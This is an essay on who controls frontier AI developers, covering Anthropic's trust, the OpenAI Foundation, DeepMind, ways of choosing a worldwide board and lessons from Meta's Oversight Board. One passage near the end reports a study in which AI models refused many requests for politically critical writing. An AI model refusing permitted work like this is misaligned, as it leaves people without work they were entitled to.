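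The trustees would have no say in a general shareholder vote. The founders would elect three directors and could reject any merger or charter amendment that required shareholder approval. But in Delaware, the board normally has to approve a merger or charter amendment first, so the founders and the trustees' four directors could each block a sale of Anthropic.

New trustees would also inherit the company's contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The board could halt a training run, but the company would still owe these payments. The flotation and an accompanying private sale raised about $117 billion after fees, enough to cover roughly 20 months of payments at that rate, ignoring all other costs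 and income. The company could afford a halt of a few weeks, but a halt of several years might bankrupt it unless existing products kept bringing in money.

The founders and employees would decide whether the trustees kept their power. They would be most likely to overrule the trust over a halt that would destroy much of the staff's wealth. The trustees would probably have more freedom to change a model's values, because that would usually cost the founders and employees less.

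### The OpenAI Foundation

Outsiders who took over the OpenAI Foundation would start from a stronger position, because it appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. They would not have to outvote three directors chosen by others, and no founders' share could defeat them in the election of directors. They could keep their power as long as they controlled the foundation's board, which chooses its own successors.

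In practice the foundation is barely independent of the company it oversees. It can dismiss the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Fortune reports that Altman selected the current board. Fried argued that its members are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He didn't expect them to do anything crazy in the near term, but thought people should judge such a structure over decades.

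The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a partial exception. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures, including stopping a model's release. Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreement keeps the chair off the commercial board but allows them to attend its meetings.

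Outside members might gain more influence from a majority on this committee than from several seats on the commercial board, because the committee could stop a release without a vote of that board. But that power would not cover training or internal use. The committee is also part of the foundation, and the foundation's board could try to change the committee's members if it disliked their decisions.

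One board seat can bring a lot of expertise into a company but gives its holder little power to force decisions. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can ask to see records, question managers and make it awkward for colleagues to claim that nobody warned them of the danger. But he has only one vote, so he can't stop a project without allies, and the foundation didn't appoint him to represent any constituency.

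### When OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had, on paper, almost everything a designer of outside control could want. It controlled the commercial company, no shareholder could vote it out, and half of its members did not work at OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen list six directors: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority and dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with the board. Brockman took no part in the dismissal.

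The directors could not sustain their decision to fire Altman. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, its largest investor, had no vote on the board but offered jobs to Altman and the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and so did Sutskever. If they had left, the board would have controlled very little, so the directors reinstated Altman.

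Drawing a board's members from around the world would not automatically give it what it needs to dismiss a popular chief executive: a successor the staff will accept, reasons it can publish, and enough money to withstand investors' anger. Such a board might have had more public support than the OpenAI directors did, especially if it had explained itself better, but supporters in Jakarta or Lagos could not have kept the engineers in San Francisco from leaving.

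If Anthropic's employees and founders can use their shares to overrule the trust, employees would not have to threaten to leave to get their way. A shareholder vote would be more orderly than a revolt, but it would give legal force to the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

A walkout is a serious threat while a company needs its engineers, but that threat may weaken as AI takes over more of their work. If models could do most of it, employees would find it harder to reverse a board's decision, whether the board was stopping a dangerous project or insisting on one. Formal control would then matter more, which strengthens the case for settling who has it before AGI arrives.

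### DeepMind and companies that founders control

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to keep the lab's most important technology out of Google's sole control. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson described an agreement, signed before the sale, that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. DeepMind and Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and the public could not check whether it was independent or even active.

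DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they had proposed the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. According to Olson, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

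DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power once Google owned the lab and funded its research. They could have resigned, but Google would have kept the company. Anthropic, by contrast, created its Class T shares in 2023, years before going public, and later investors knew about those shares when they invested. Anyone who wants to give outsiders control over a company should probably secure it before the company needs its next large investment.

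At most other leading American developers, outsiders would need the founders' permission to get binding power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares with extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares this common arrangement with Anthropic's. Other shareholders can propose a board with worldwide representation, but the founders can defeat it even if every other shareholder supports it.

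Going public with more than one class of shares is becoming more common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Among all new listings, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

One advantage of founder control here is that a willing founder can act without persuading anyone else. Zuckerberg, for example, could ask Meta's board to create a special share class and then supply the votes to approve it. A company's home government could also require it to accept outside directors, as Germany does with employee representatives, but would have little reason to reserve the seats for foreigners. Without a willing founder or a law, outsiders could get only what the company chose to offer, and they would have to rely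 on a contract to stop the company from taking it back.

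## How members could be chosen to represent the world

If a founder or a new law gave people around the world seats on the body that controls a developer, someone would still have to decide who fills them. Users or the public could elect the members, governments could appoint them, organized groups such as trade unions and scientific academies could nominate them, a lottery could pick ordinary citizens, or the company could choose.

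| Method | Whom members answer to | Cost | How to game it | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election by users or the public | Voters, if there is a next election | High, largely for checking who the voters are | Register supporters in bulk or appeal to national pride | Whatever voters reward |
| Appointment by governments | The government that sent them | Low for the company | Trade seats for favours or send loyalists | Diplomacy and regulation, sometimes science |
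| Nomination by constituencies | The organization that nominated them | Moderate | Fund, found or take over a nominating organization | High in each group's own subject |
| Random selection | Nobody in particular | High per member, for recruiting, teaching and interpreting | Slant the recruiting or the briefings | Little at first |
| Choice by the company | In practice, the company | Low | Pick people who will agree | As much as the company wants |

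### Electing members

The best test of a worldwide election comes from the internet's naming system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian nonprofit that took over running that system from the US government. In October 2000 it let internet users elect five of its 19 directors, one from each region of the world. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free. ICANN then sent them a PIN by post, which they had to enter on its website before voting.

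The registration figures below are preliminary totals from ICANN. The other figures come from the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, an American organization that monitors elections.

| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Turnout among activated members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% |
| Asia-Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% |
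| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% |
| World | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% |

The 44.5% turnout figure leaves out many of the people who registered, almost four in five of whom never voted. Some lost interest, and others never received the letter, perhaps because ICANN addressed every envelope in the Latin alphabet. Hundreds of millions of other eligible people never registered.

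In ICANN's election, the 130 African voters elected one director, and so did the 17,745 in Asia-Pacific, so an African vote counted about 136 times as much. ICANN's election committee accepted this kind of imbalance because it thought a single worldwide ballot would probably shut out regions where few people were online.

ICANN had prepared for about 20,000 registrations at most. A late surge, mainly from Asia-Pacific, overwhelmed its server, and an unknown number of people gave up. The Carter Center's observer noted that somebody in Asia had apparently registered voters in batches. According to a Japanese campaign group, a Japanese corporation and some government agencies had drummed up votes for a Japanese candidate. The observer still judged the election acceptable as an experiment, and mentioned an argument that its real safeguard was that too little was at stake for anyone to bother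 stealing it. An election for control of AGI would not have that protection. People might also use AI to invent voters, which would make a postal address and a PIN a weak defence.

The voters showed some judgement about technology. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, a Cisco network engineer who had accused ICANN's management of colluding with special interests, and Europeans chose Andy Mueller-Maguhn, a member of a German hackers' club (InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names*). But ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, concluded that elections by a self-selected pool of unknown voters were "fatally flawed". In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), he complained that three years of argument about the elections had used up much of a small organization's money and attention. Money was a constraint. NAIS, a study by academics and nonprofit groups, put the initial cost of a 2002 election and a membership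 organization at about $450,000, or roughly $13 a vote if turnout matched that of 2000.

In March 2002 the board met in Accra and in effect ended the elections, by 14 votes to 1 with two abstentions. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002) record its objection to relying on "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". Of the five directors whom users had elected, three voted in favour, Auerbach voted against and Mueller-Maguhn abstained. An amendment to guarantee the five some kind of successors failed by 12 votes to 5.

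The elected directors were a minority on a board that could abolish their seats. NAIS had suggested requiring more than two-thirds of the board to approve structural changes, so that at least some elected directors would have to agree. Anyone who sets up an election for a developer's board should put a rule like this in the founding documents, because the winners are likely to be critics of management.

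ICANN could also have kept elections but narrowed the electorate. The At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) proposed giving the vote to individual domain name holders. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be its account holders, whom it can identify more easily than the public. But a dangerous training run threatens people without accounts just as much, and customers have a reason to prefer cheap, early releases.

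Facebook let its account holders vote on its rules, though not on its directors, and few took part. It promised to obey the result only if 30% of active users voted. In 2009 about 0.3% of its 200 million users did, when 60 million votes were needed, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Facebook's general counsel said the company would lower the threshold, but it was still 30% in June 2012, when 342,632 of 900 million users voted (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012)).

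That November, Facebook proposed changes that included abolishing user votes, and users voted on the proposal in December. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88% wanted to keep the existing policies, according to the company's count in *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012). Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result would have needed about 450 times as many voters. The company went ahead with the changes.

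Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, wrote that the company had tried hard to get people to vote, through emails and their news feeds. A critic in the Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice* had called the June vote a farce whose outcome Facebook had designed, since nobody could expect 300 million votes in a week. But without a high threshold, fewer than one user in a thousand would have set the rules for everybody else. An election for directors produces a winner at any turnout, but a director elected by 0.07% of users would have trouble persuading the rest of the board that the world supported them.

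### Governments and organized groups

Lynn wanted governments to nominate five of ICANN's 15 trustees. He called governments "the most evolved and best legitimated representatives" of their populations, and thought they had a better claim to speak for the public than a few thousand volunteers. That May, a reform committee rejected the idea (Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal*).

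Having governments appoint members is practical because governments already know who their citizens are and can provide a member with staff and security clearances. But the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies. A member appointed by an autocrat answers to the autocrat, and the people under that autocrat's rule might be better off with no member at all. Governments also have a conflict of interest in judging military AI, because they buy it.

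An American developer must also follow US export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even inside the company's offices. Permanent residents and some others are exempt, but a Chinese appointee might be unable to see some of the records a director needs.

ICANN largely settled on nomination by organized groups. A committee drawn mostly from its communities now picks eight of its 16 voting directors, technical and commercial bodies choose six, organizations of individual users choose one, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. Another example is the Global Fund, which pays to treat and prevent AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It gives three of its board's 20 votes to nonprofit groups and communities affected by the diseases, while governments hold most of the others.

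Such organizations outlast an election campaign, so they can brief the member they chose, follow what that member does and choose someone else next time. For AGI they might include scientific academies, trade unions, consumer groups and churches. But somebody must decide which organizations count, and a developer could give money to friendly ones. Letting organizations choose also doesn't ensure geographical balance. When ICANN's technical and commercial groups chose nine directors before the 2000 election, they didn't provide for regional balance, so the five seats that users filled had to satisfy ICANN's regional rule by themselves.

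### Citizens chosen by lot

A lottery reaches people who would never stand for election or join an organization. In 2021 campaigners and researchers used one to create the Global Assembly, a body of 100 people who discussed the climate crisis. A computer picked 100 points on a world map, favouring densely populated places. Local organizations near each point recruited several candidates, and a second draw chose a final group that roughly matched the world's population in traits such as age, gender and education.

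Members met online for nearly 70 hours over about eleven weeks, with interpreters and local hosts. They presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had to act on it. The local hosts also recruited members and could approach people they already knew, which made the selection less random. Whoever wrote the briefings could also influence the result, since most members started with little knowledge of climate policy.

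Public deliberation about AI has also lacked power. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic later published a 79-page constitution for Claude that doesn't mention the experiment or use its lessons, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026).

Appointing randomly chosen citizens as company directors would solve that problem but create others. The citizens would take on a director's legal duties and need months of teaching before they could question an engineer, and no voter or organization could replace them for doing badly. It may be better to use a lottery to select a large assembly that interviews candidates for the board and votes on whether to keep sitting directors. Its members would have to judge people, as jurors do, and a developer would find it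 hard to win over 100 strangers who serve only once.

### Letting the company choose

Letting the company choose the members is the cheapest and most common method. Meta, for example, picked the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, then chose the other members with them. A company can find experts this way, but it can also avoid anyone likely to cause trouble.

Google's AI ethics council, which lasted nine days in 2019, failed for a different reason, a dispute over its membership. It had eight members and was due to meet four times a year (MIT Technology Review, *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*). They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. A group called Googlers Against Transphobia launched a petition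 to remove James, which nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed (Common Dreams, *Worker Power Wins*, 2019). Another member declined the invitation within a week (Bloomberg, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*). Google then ended the council, writing that it "can't function as we wanted" (Google, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, 2019).

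Google had apparently wanted a range of opinion. A board that reflected the world would have a wider range, including people whose views on gay and transgender rights many of the petitioners would find at least as objectionable as James's. A company can more easily resist such pressure from staff when someone else has chosen the member. If Indian trade unions had nominated a director, Google could have told its employees that it had no right to reverse the choice, and the unions would have complained if it had tried.

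### What directors from abroad do on company boards

Ordinary companies have had directors from abroad for decades, and their record is mixed. *Globalizing the Boardroom* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2012) compared large American companies that had independent directors based abroad with those that didn't. The directors from abroad missed more board meetings. Their companies were more likely to intentionally misreport their accounts, paid their chief executives more, and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. These companies also performed worse overall, particularly if they did little business in the director's home region.

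The same study also found that these companies made better deals when they bought a business in the director's home region. So directors from abroad seem good at advising on what they know but bad at supervising managers from a distance.

The comparison doesn't prove that distance caused the weak supervision, since a chief executive who dislikes scrutiny might prefer directors who live far away. Studies elsewhere are also more favourable to foreign directors. Lars Oxelheim and Trond Randøy (2003) found that Norwegian and Swedish companies with a British or North American outsider on the board had higher market values. Mihail Miletkov, Annette Poulsen and Babajide Wintoki (2017) compared companies in many countries and found that foreign directors helped more where local legal institutions were weak, especially if the director came from a country with stronger ones. That last finding is less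 encouraging for a developer in California, where courts are already fairly strong.

Such directors would still know things that Californian managers don't, such as how a model behaves in Hausa or how a party in Indonesia might use it to win an election. To supervise a training run, though, they would need time with the engineers and the records. A developer could make the seats full-time, pay members well and require them to live near its offices, which ought to improve attendance. But a member who moves from Lagos to San Francisco may know much less about home after six years.

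### Sharing 15 seats among the regions

Somebody must also decide how many members each part of the world gets. The table below divides 15 seats among ICANN's five regions in proportion to their populations, using UN estimates for 2025. Each region's share is rounded down, and any seats left over go to the regions that lost the largest fractions to rounding. North America, for example, has 4.7% of the world's people, so its share is 0.71 of a seat. That rounds down to zero, but it gets one of the leftover seats.

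| Region | Population (billions) | Seats by population | Seats by square root of population | Equal seats | Seats by votes in ICANN's 2000 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 4.88 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Africa | 1.55 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Europe | 0.74 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| North America | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Under the population rule, Asia-Pacific has a majority by itself. Under equal shares, it has a fifth of the seats for almost three-fifths of humanity. North America then has one seat for every 130 million people, compared with one for every 1.6 billion in Asia-Pacific. Africa gets three seats under each of the first three rules. If seats follow turnout, Africa gets none and Europe gains the most.

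In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose made an argument for using the square root of population. Suppose that people in each region vote at random, as if by tossing coins, and that the region's members all follow its majority. One person's chance of deciding the region's result then shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. In a region with 100 times as many people, each person has a tenth of the chance, so the region needs ten times the weight to give everyone equal influence. The same formula can set the weight of a member's vote instead of the number of seats. Real voters don't choose at random, and the argument gets weaker when millions of them lean the same way.

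In the table, the square roots of the populations in millions are about 70 for Asia-Pacific, 39 for Africa, 27 for Europe, 26 for Latin America and 20 for North America. They add up to 182, so Asia-Pacific gets 70/182 of the 15 seats, or 5.8, which rounds to six.

Whoever draws the regions can change how many seats an area gets without changing the formula. If Asia-Pacific were two regions of equal size, its total would rise from six seats to seven under the square-root rule and from three to five under equal shares, but would stay at nine under the population rule. Asia-Pacific also contains China, India, Japan, Iran and Australia, and a member from any one of them would struggle to speak for the others. In North America, about 90% of people live in the United States, so Canadians would rarely decide anything.

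Dividing seats in proportion to the square root of each region's population is probably the most defensible method for a board of this size. No region could win a vote alone, and none would have just one member to represent hundreds of millions of people.

### Whom people say they would trust

The most recent large experiment on public opinion gives modest support to international bodies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. To measure how much each feature changed people's choices, the proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the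 rules were national or international.

Aiming at safety made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to win. Having governments write the rules, or making the rules international, added only about three points each. People rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so they seem to care much more about whether AI is regulated than about who regulates it.

The averages also hide a problem for anyone who wants to put foreigners in charge of an American or Chinese developer. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred firms to governments as rule-makers. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask about company boards, and someone who wants international regulation may not want a Brazilian or a German to help run Anthropic.

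Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis*, which covered trust in institutions generally and not AI specifically, found that trust in the UN fell from 2024 to 2025. Scientists and nonprofit groups kept the highest ratings and global companies were near the bottom, which is some reason to let scientific academies and nonprofits nominate members.

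In three survey rounds between March and August 2025, people said that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives could. They trusted their chatbots but not the companies behind them (Collective Intelligence Project, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*). Across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). A worldwide board would therefore lose some of its appeal if people saw it as a tool of the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

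Older survey results are harder to reconcile. In a 2024 poll that *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites, people preferred AI developers to regulate AI, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found in 2020 that Americans most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI, and trusted government institutions less than technology companies (*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025)). Most people have probably never thought about who should govern AGI, and small changes in a question can change their answers.

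### Would such a board represent anyone?

On a board of 15, each member would represent about 550 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. A member of India's lower house represents about 2.7 million, which is already a lot. The board's members would probably also be unlike most of the people they represent. A Kenyan banker with an American degree may have more in common with an American banker than with a Kenyan farmer, so members from 15 different countries could still share the same point of view.

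In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated two ideas that this objection relies on: resembling people, and acting for them and answering to them. Varying only the nationalities of a board's members makes the board slightly more like the world's people, but doesn't make it act for them or answer to them.

Having representatives who resemble the people they represent can still change decisions. India reserved the leadership of a third of its village councils for women, and chose those councils at random in the areas that Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied (2004). Councils led by women invested more in what local women had asked for, such as drinking water. Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that shared experience matters most when people have not yet worked out what they want on an issue, because their representative then has to guess.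 Most of the world is in roughly that position on AGI. But the women leading India's councils lived among the villagers who had elected them, unlike a director in San Francisco.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that authority over the principles that govern AI belongs in public institutions, because "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". That argument would rule out a worldwide company board, however diverse. It is a good reason not to call such a board a world parliament, but not a reason to prefer the present boards, which have no democratic authority either and whose members know much less about how most people live. Until public institutions can do the job, a worldwide board has to be better than the one it replaces, and it could be better without representing everyone.

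A diverse board still needs a way to remove a bad member. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but they decide among themselves who stays. If the groups that nominated a trustee, or an assembly chosen by lot, made that decision instead, people outside the company would have some power over the trustee. They would also need to know how the trustee had voted, so the trust would have to publish each trustee's votes, delaying any that would expose a security flaw.

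## What Meta's Oversight Board shows about a worldwide board set up by one company

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest working precedent for a widened company board. Its members come from around the world, and Meta has promised to obey some of their decisions. But the board doesn't control Meta. It can't appoint a director or dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, and it mostly rules on which posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

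Zuckerberg first suggested "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, just over a week before he testified to Congress. The company, then called Facebook, was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data without their consent, and over hate speech during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Douek (2024) argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that Zuckerberg's main aim was to get the public to accept Meta's decisions, not necessarily to improve them.

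### Members, money and cases

The board's charter planned for 40 members, each serving up to three terms of three years. Douek found that the board had never had more than 23. By August 2026 it had 20, according to Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor and board member, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, as the board's co-chairs point out in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). The board's membership doesn't reflect that very well. A founding member wrote in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the board needed more people from outside North America and Europe, and fewer lawyers.

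Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back or dismiss members over a ruling it dislikes, but it decides whether to add more. The money committed by late 2025 covered the board's work up to 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, so Meta will soon have to decide whether to extend the funding.

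A case usually begins when a user who has lost an appeal inside Meta appeals to the board, although Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a few, invites public comments and asks Meta questions. A panel of five, with at least one member from the region concerned, considers whether Meta followed its own rules and whether those rules respect international human rights law. A majority of the full board must approve the panel's decision before the board publishes it with reasons.

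Meta has promised to restore or remove a disputed post as the board decides, unless that would break the law, and to treat identical posts in similar contexts the same way. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta only has to reply within 60 days. The charter doesn't specify a way to enforce even the promise about posts. Douek concludes that the rulings technically bind no one, so it is uncertain whether anyone could successfully sue Meta for ignoring one.

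### Two hundred decisions

By December 2025 the board had published more than 200 decisions and made 317 recommendations, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. That isn't many decisions for five years. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, or about 200 appeals every 70 seconds.

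Some cases took most of a year, although the board can decide urgent ones within 30 days. The trust's $280 million divided by 200 decisions is about $1.4 million each. This figure is crude because the money also paid for policy advice, the board may not have spent it all, and the total leaves out anything Meta has added since 2022.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, thinks the complaint about its small caseload is misguided. Many appeals concern plain mistakes that Meta will readily reverse, and a single recommendation can affect millions of other posts. Yoshino agrees that the board's recommendations have mattered more than its rulings. For example, Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they broke. It also agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan, "marg bar Khamenei", which the board read as "down with Khamenei" and not as a threat.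 Posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the Instagram accounts that the board compared, though the protests might explain part of that rise.

The board counts 75% of its recommendations as implemented, including some that Meta adopted only in part, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos 2026). The board's staff ask Meta for proof, but the board is still assessing its own success. Douek's more basic objection is that the board tracks whether Meta changes its systems, not whether users are any better off.

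After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protected elections, including figures the public could see. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had created such a framework. The board reported the recommendation as implemented, but said it had not yet been able to assess the results. In October 2026 the board complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing whether its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

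### When Meta had more to lose

The board says Meta has obeyed all its rulings on individual posts. The hardest test came in 2023, when the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalls worrying that Hun Sen might expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta removed the video. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts, but this recommendation wasn't binding, and Meta declined to follow it.

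The board has sometimes avoided using its power. In 2021 Meta asked it to review the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but left Meta to decide how long it should last. Douek thinks the board has too often avoided the most controversial cases, which it was created to handle.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow some kinds of speech that it had previously banned as hateful. This was a much bigger decision than one about any single post, and Platformer reports that it took the board by surprise. The board first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking, and did not criticize Meta's haste until April. The board could not have stopped the changes, because Meta had kept the right to rewrite its own rules. By September 2026 Meta was planning to test user-written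 notes, its replacement for fact-checkers, in 16 Latin American countries. The board warned of the risks, according to the German news report *Meta* (2026).

Platformer also criticized the board's silence during a bad year for Meta. Reporters had revealed company policies that let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and internal projections that scams and advertisements for banned goods would bring in $16 billion in 2024. Meta disputes much of the reporting about its conduct that year. Advertising and product design were outside the board's remit, but its members were free to comment. Klonick blamed the members' pay, telling Platformer that for many of them the job was "just a very nice paycheck". She reluctantly gave the board a C but still thought it worth creating.

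Paolo Carozza, one of the co-chairs, accepted that the board could say more and thought that behaving like a court had constrained it. It has since become more outspoken. In August 2026 it published *Teen Safety Online cannot become a Two-Tier System* (Oversight Board, 2026), which commented on a Californian legal settlement. Two months later the co-chairs criticized Meta for removing an account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). A pilot begun in 2026 also lets the board review some of Meta's decisions about whole accounts, which were previously outside its remit.

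These changes are modest. Douek compares Meta to authoritarian governments that let their courts be fairly independent but keep the most important matters away from them. The comparison fits the events of January 2025 well. A developer could likewise make a worldwide board completely independent but let it decide only minor matters, such as complaints about a chatbot's tone.

### What the board's members want from AI companies

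Several members now want AI companies to learn from the board. Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons, with funding that the company could not take back. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The company would have to respond publicly even to advice it rejected, and it could not rewrite the body's standards whenever they became inconvenient. Yoshino and Lemos criticize Anthropic's trust for its secrecy and short terms.

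A large developer could easily afford to give a board secure funding. A board that spent $40 million a year could operate indefinitely on an endowment of about $1 billion, if it could safely draw 4% a year. An endowment would also address Klonick's worry better than a trust that Meta refills every few years, because members would have no future payments to protect.

The proposed terms are harder to judge, because if nobody can remove members without cause, they are protected from the company but also from the people they are supposed to represent. Oversight Board members come from many countries but don't answer to anyone in them. That may suit a body that resembles a court, but it gives them a weaker claim to speak for the world. Letting outside groups decide who gets a second term would reduce this problem.

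Suzanne Nossel, another member, is more concerned with users' rights. She objected in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives users no rights and no way to appeal. She wants companies to explain decisions that affect users and let them contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals, with an independent body to check the company's judgement. Such a body could examine refusals like those in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), for which researchers asked AI models to write politically critical material. The models refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about places with permissive laws.

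In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on the board's experience to assess what effective oversight of the leading AI developers would require. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight. Few people know as well as these board members how a company behaves towards its overseers. But they are also recommending their own kind of institution, and the board has said it is well placed to work with other technology companies.

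### A post and a training run

The Oversight Board rules on posts, so its experience is most useful for similar decisions about how a model should answer people, and less useful for very different ones, such as whether to approve a training run.

| | Reviewing a post | Approving a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a concern | Any user who loses an appeal | Only people who know about the run |
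| What happens during the review | Meta's decision stands | The company waits |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Usually, though harm may already have spread | Perhaps not |
| Cost of obeying | Usually very little | Possibly billions of dollars |
| Standard to apply | Meta's rules and human rights law | No agreed limit on risk |

The founding member who wrote for Just Security thinks a body that acts only after harm is "structurally too slow for AI", and wants an oversight body to have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. But if a developer had to wait for approval, every delay would cost it money. It might tolerate a 30-day review for a training run that takes months to prepare, but not a review lasting most of a year. Faced with a review that long, it would probably demand a rule that no response counts as approval.

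The run would also be hard to detect. Users complain to the Oversight Board because they can see that Meta has removed their post, but people outside a developer may not know that a dangerous run has started. Yoshino says the board has only "a keyhole" into Meta's operations, and it relies on the company to answer its questions. A board that approved training runs would need a right to inspect records without asking, and engineers who could understand them. Douek notes that the Oversight Board had no engineers among its members.

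Meta's record of obeying its Oversight Board is weak evidence that a developer would abandon an expensive training run because a board told it to. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. The Hun Sen case is better evidence because obeying put Meta's business in Cambodia at risk, but Cambodia is a small market. A board that might have to stop a run worth billions should have its veto written into the company's charter rather than rely on a promise.

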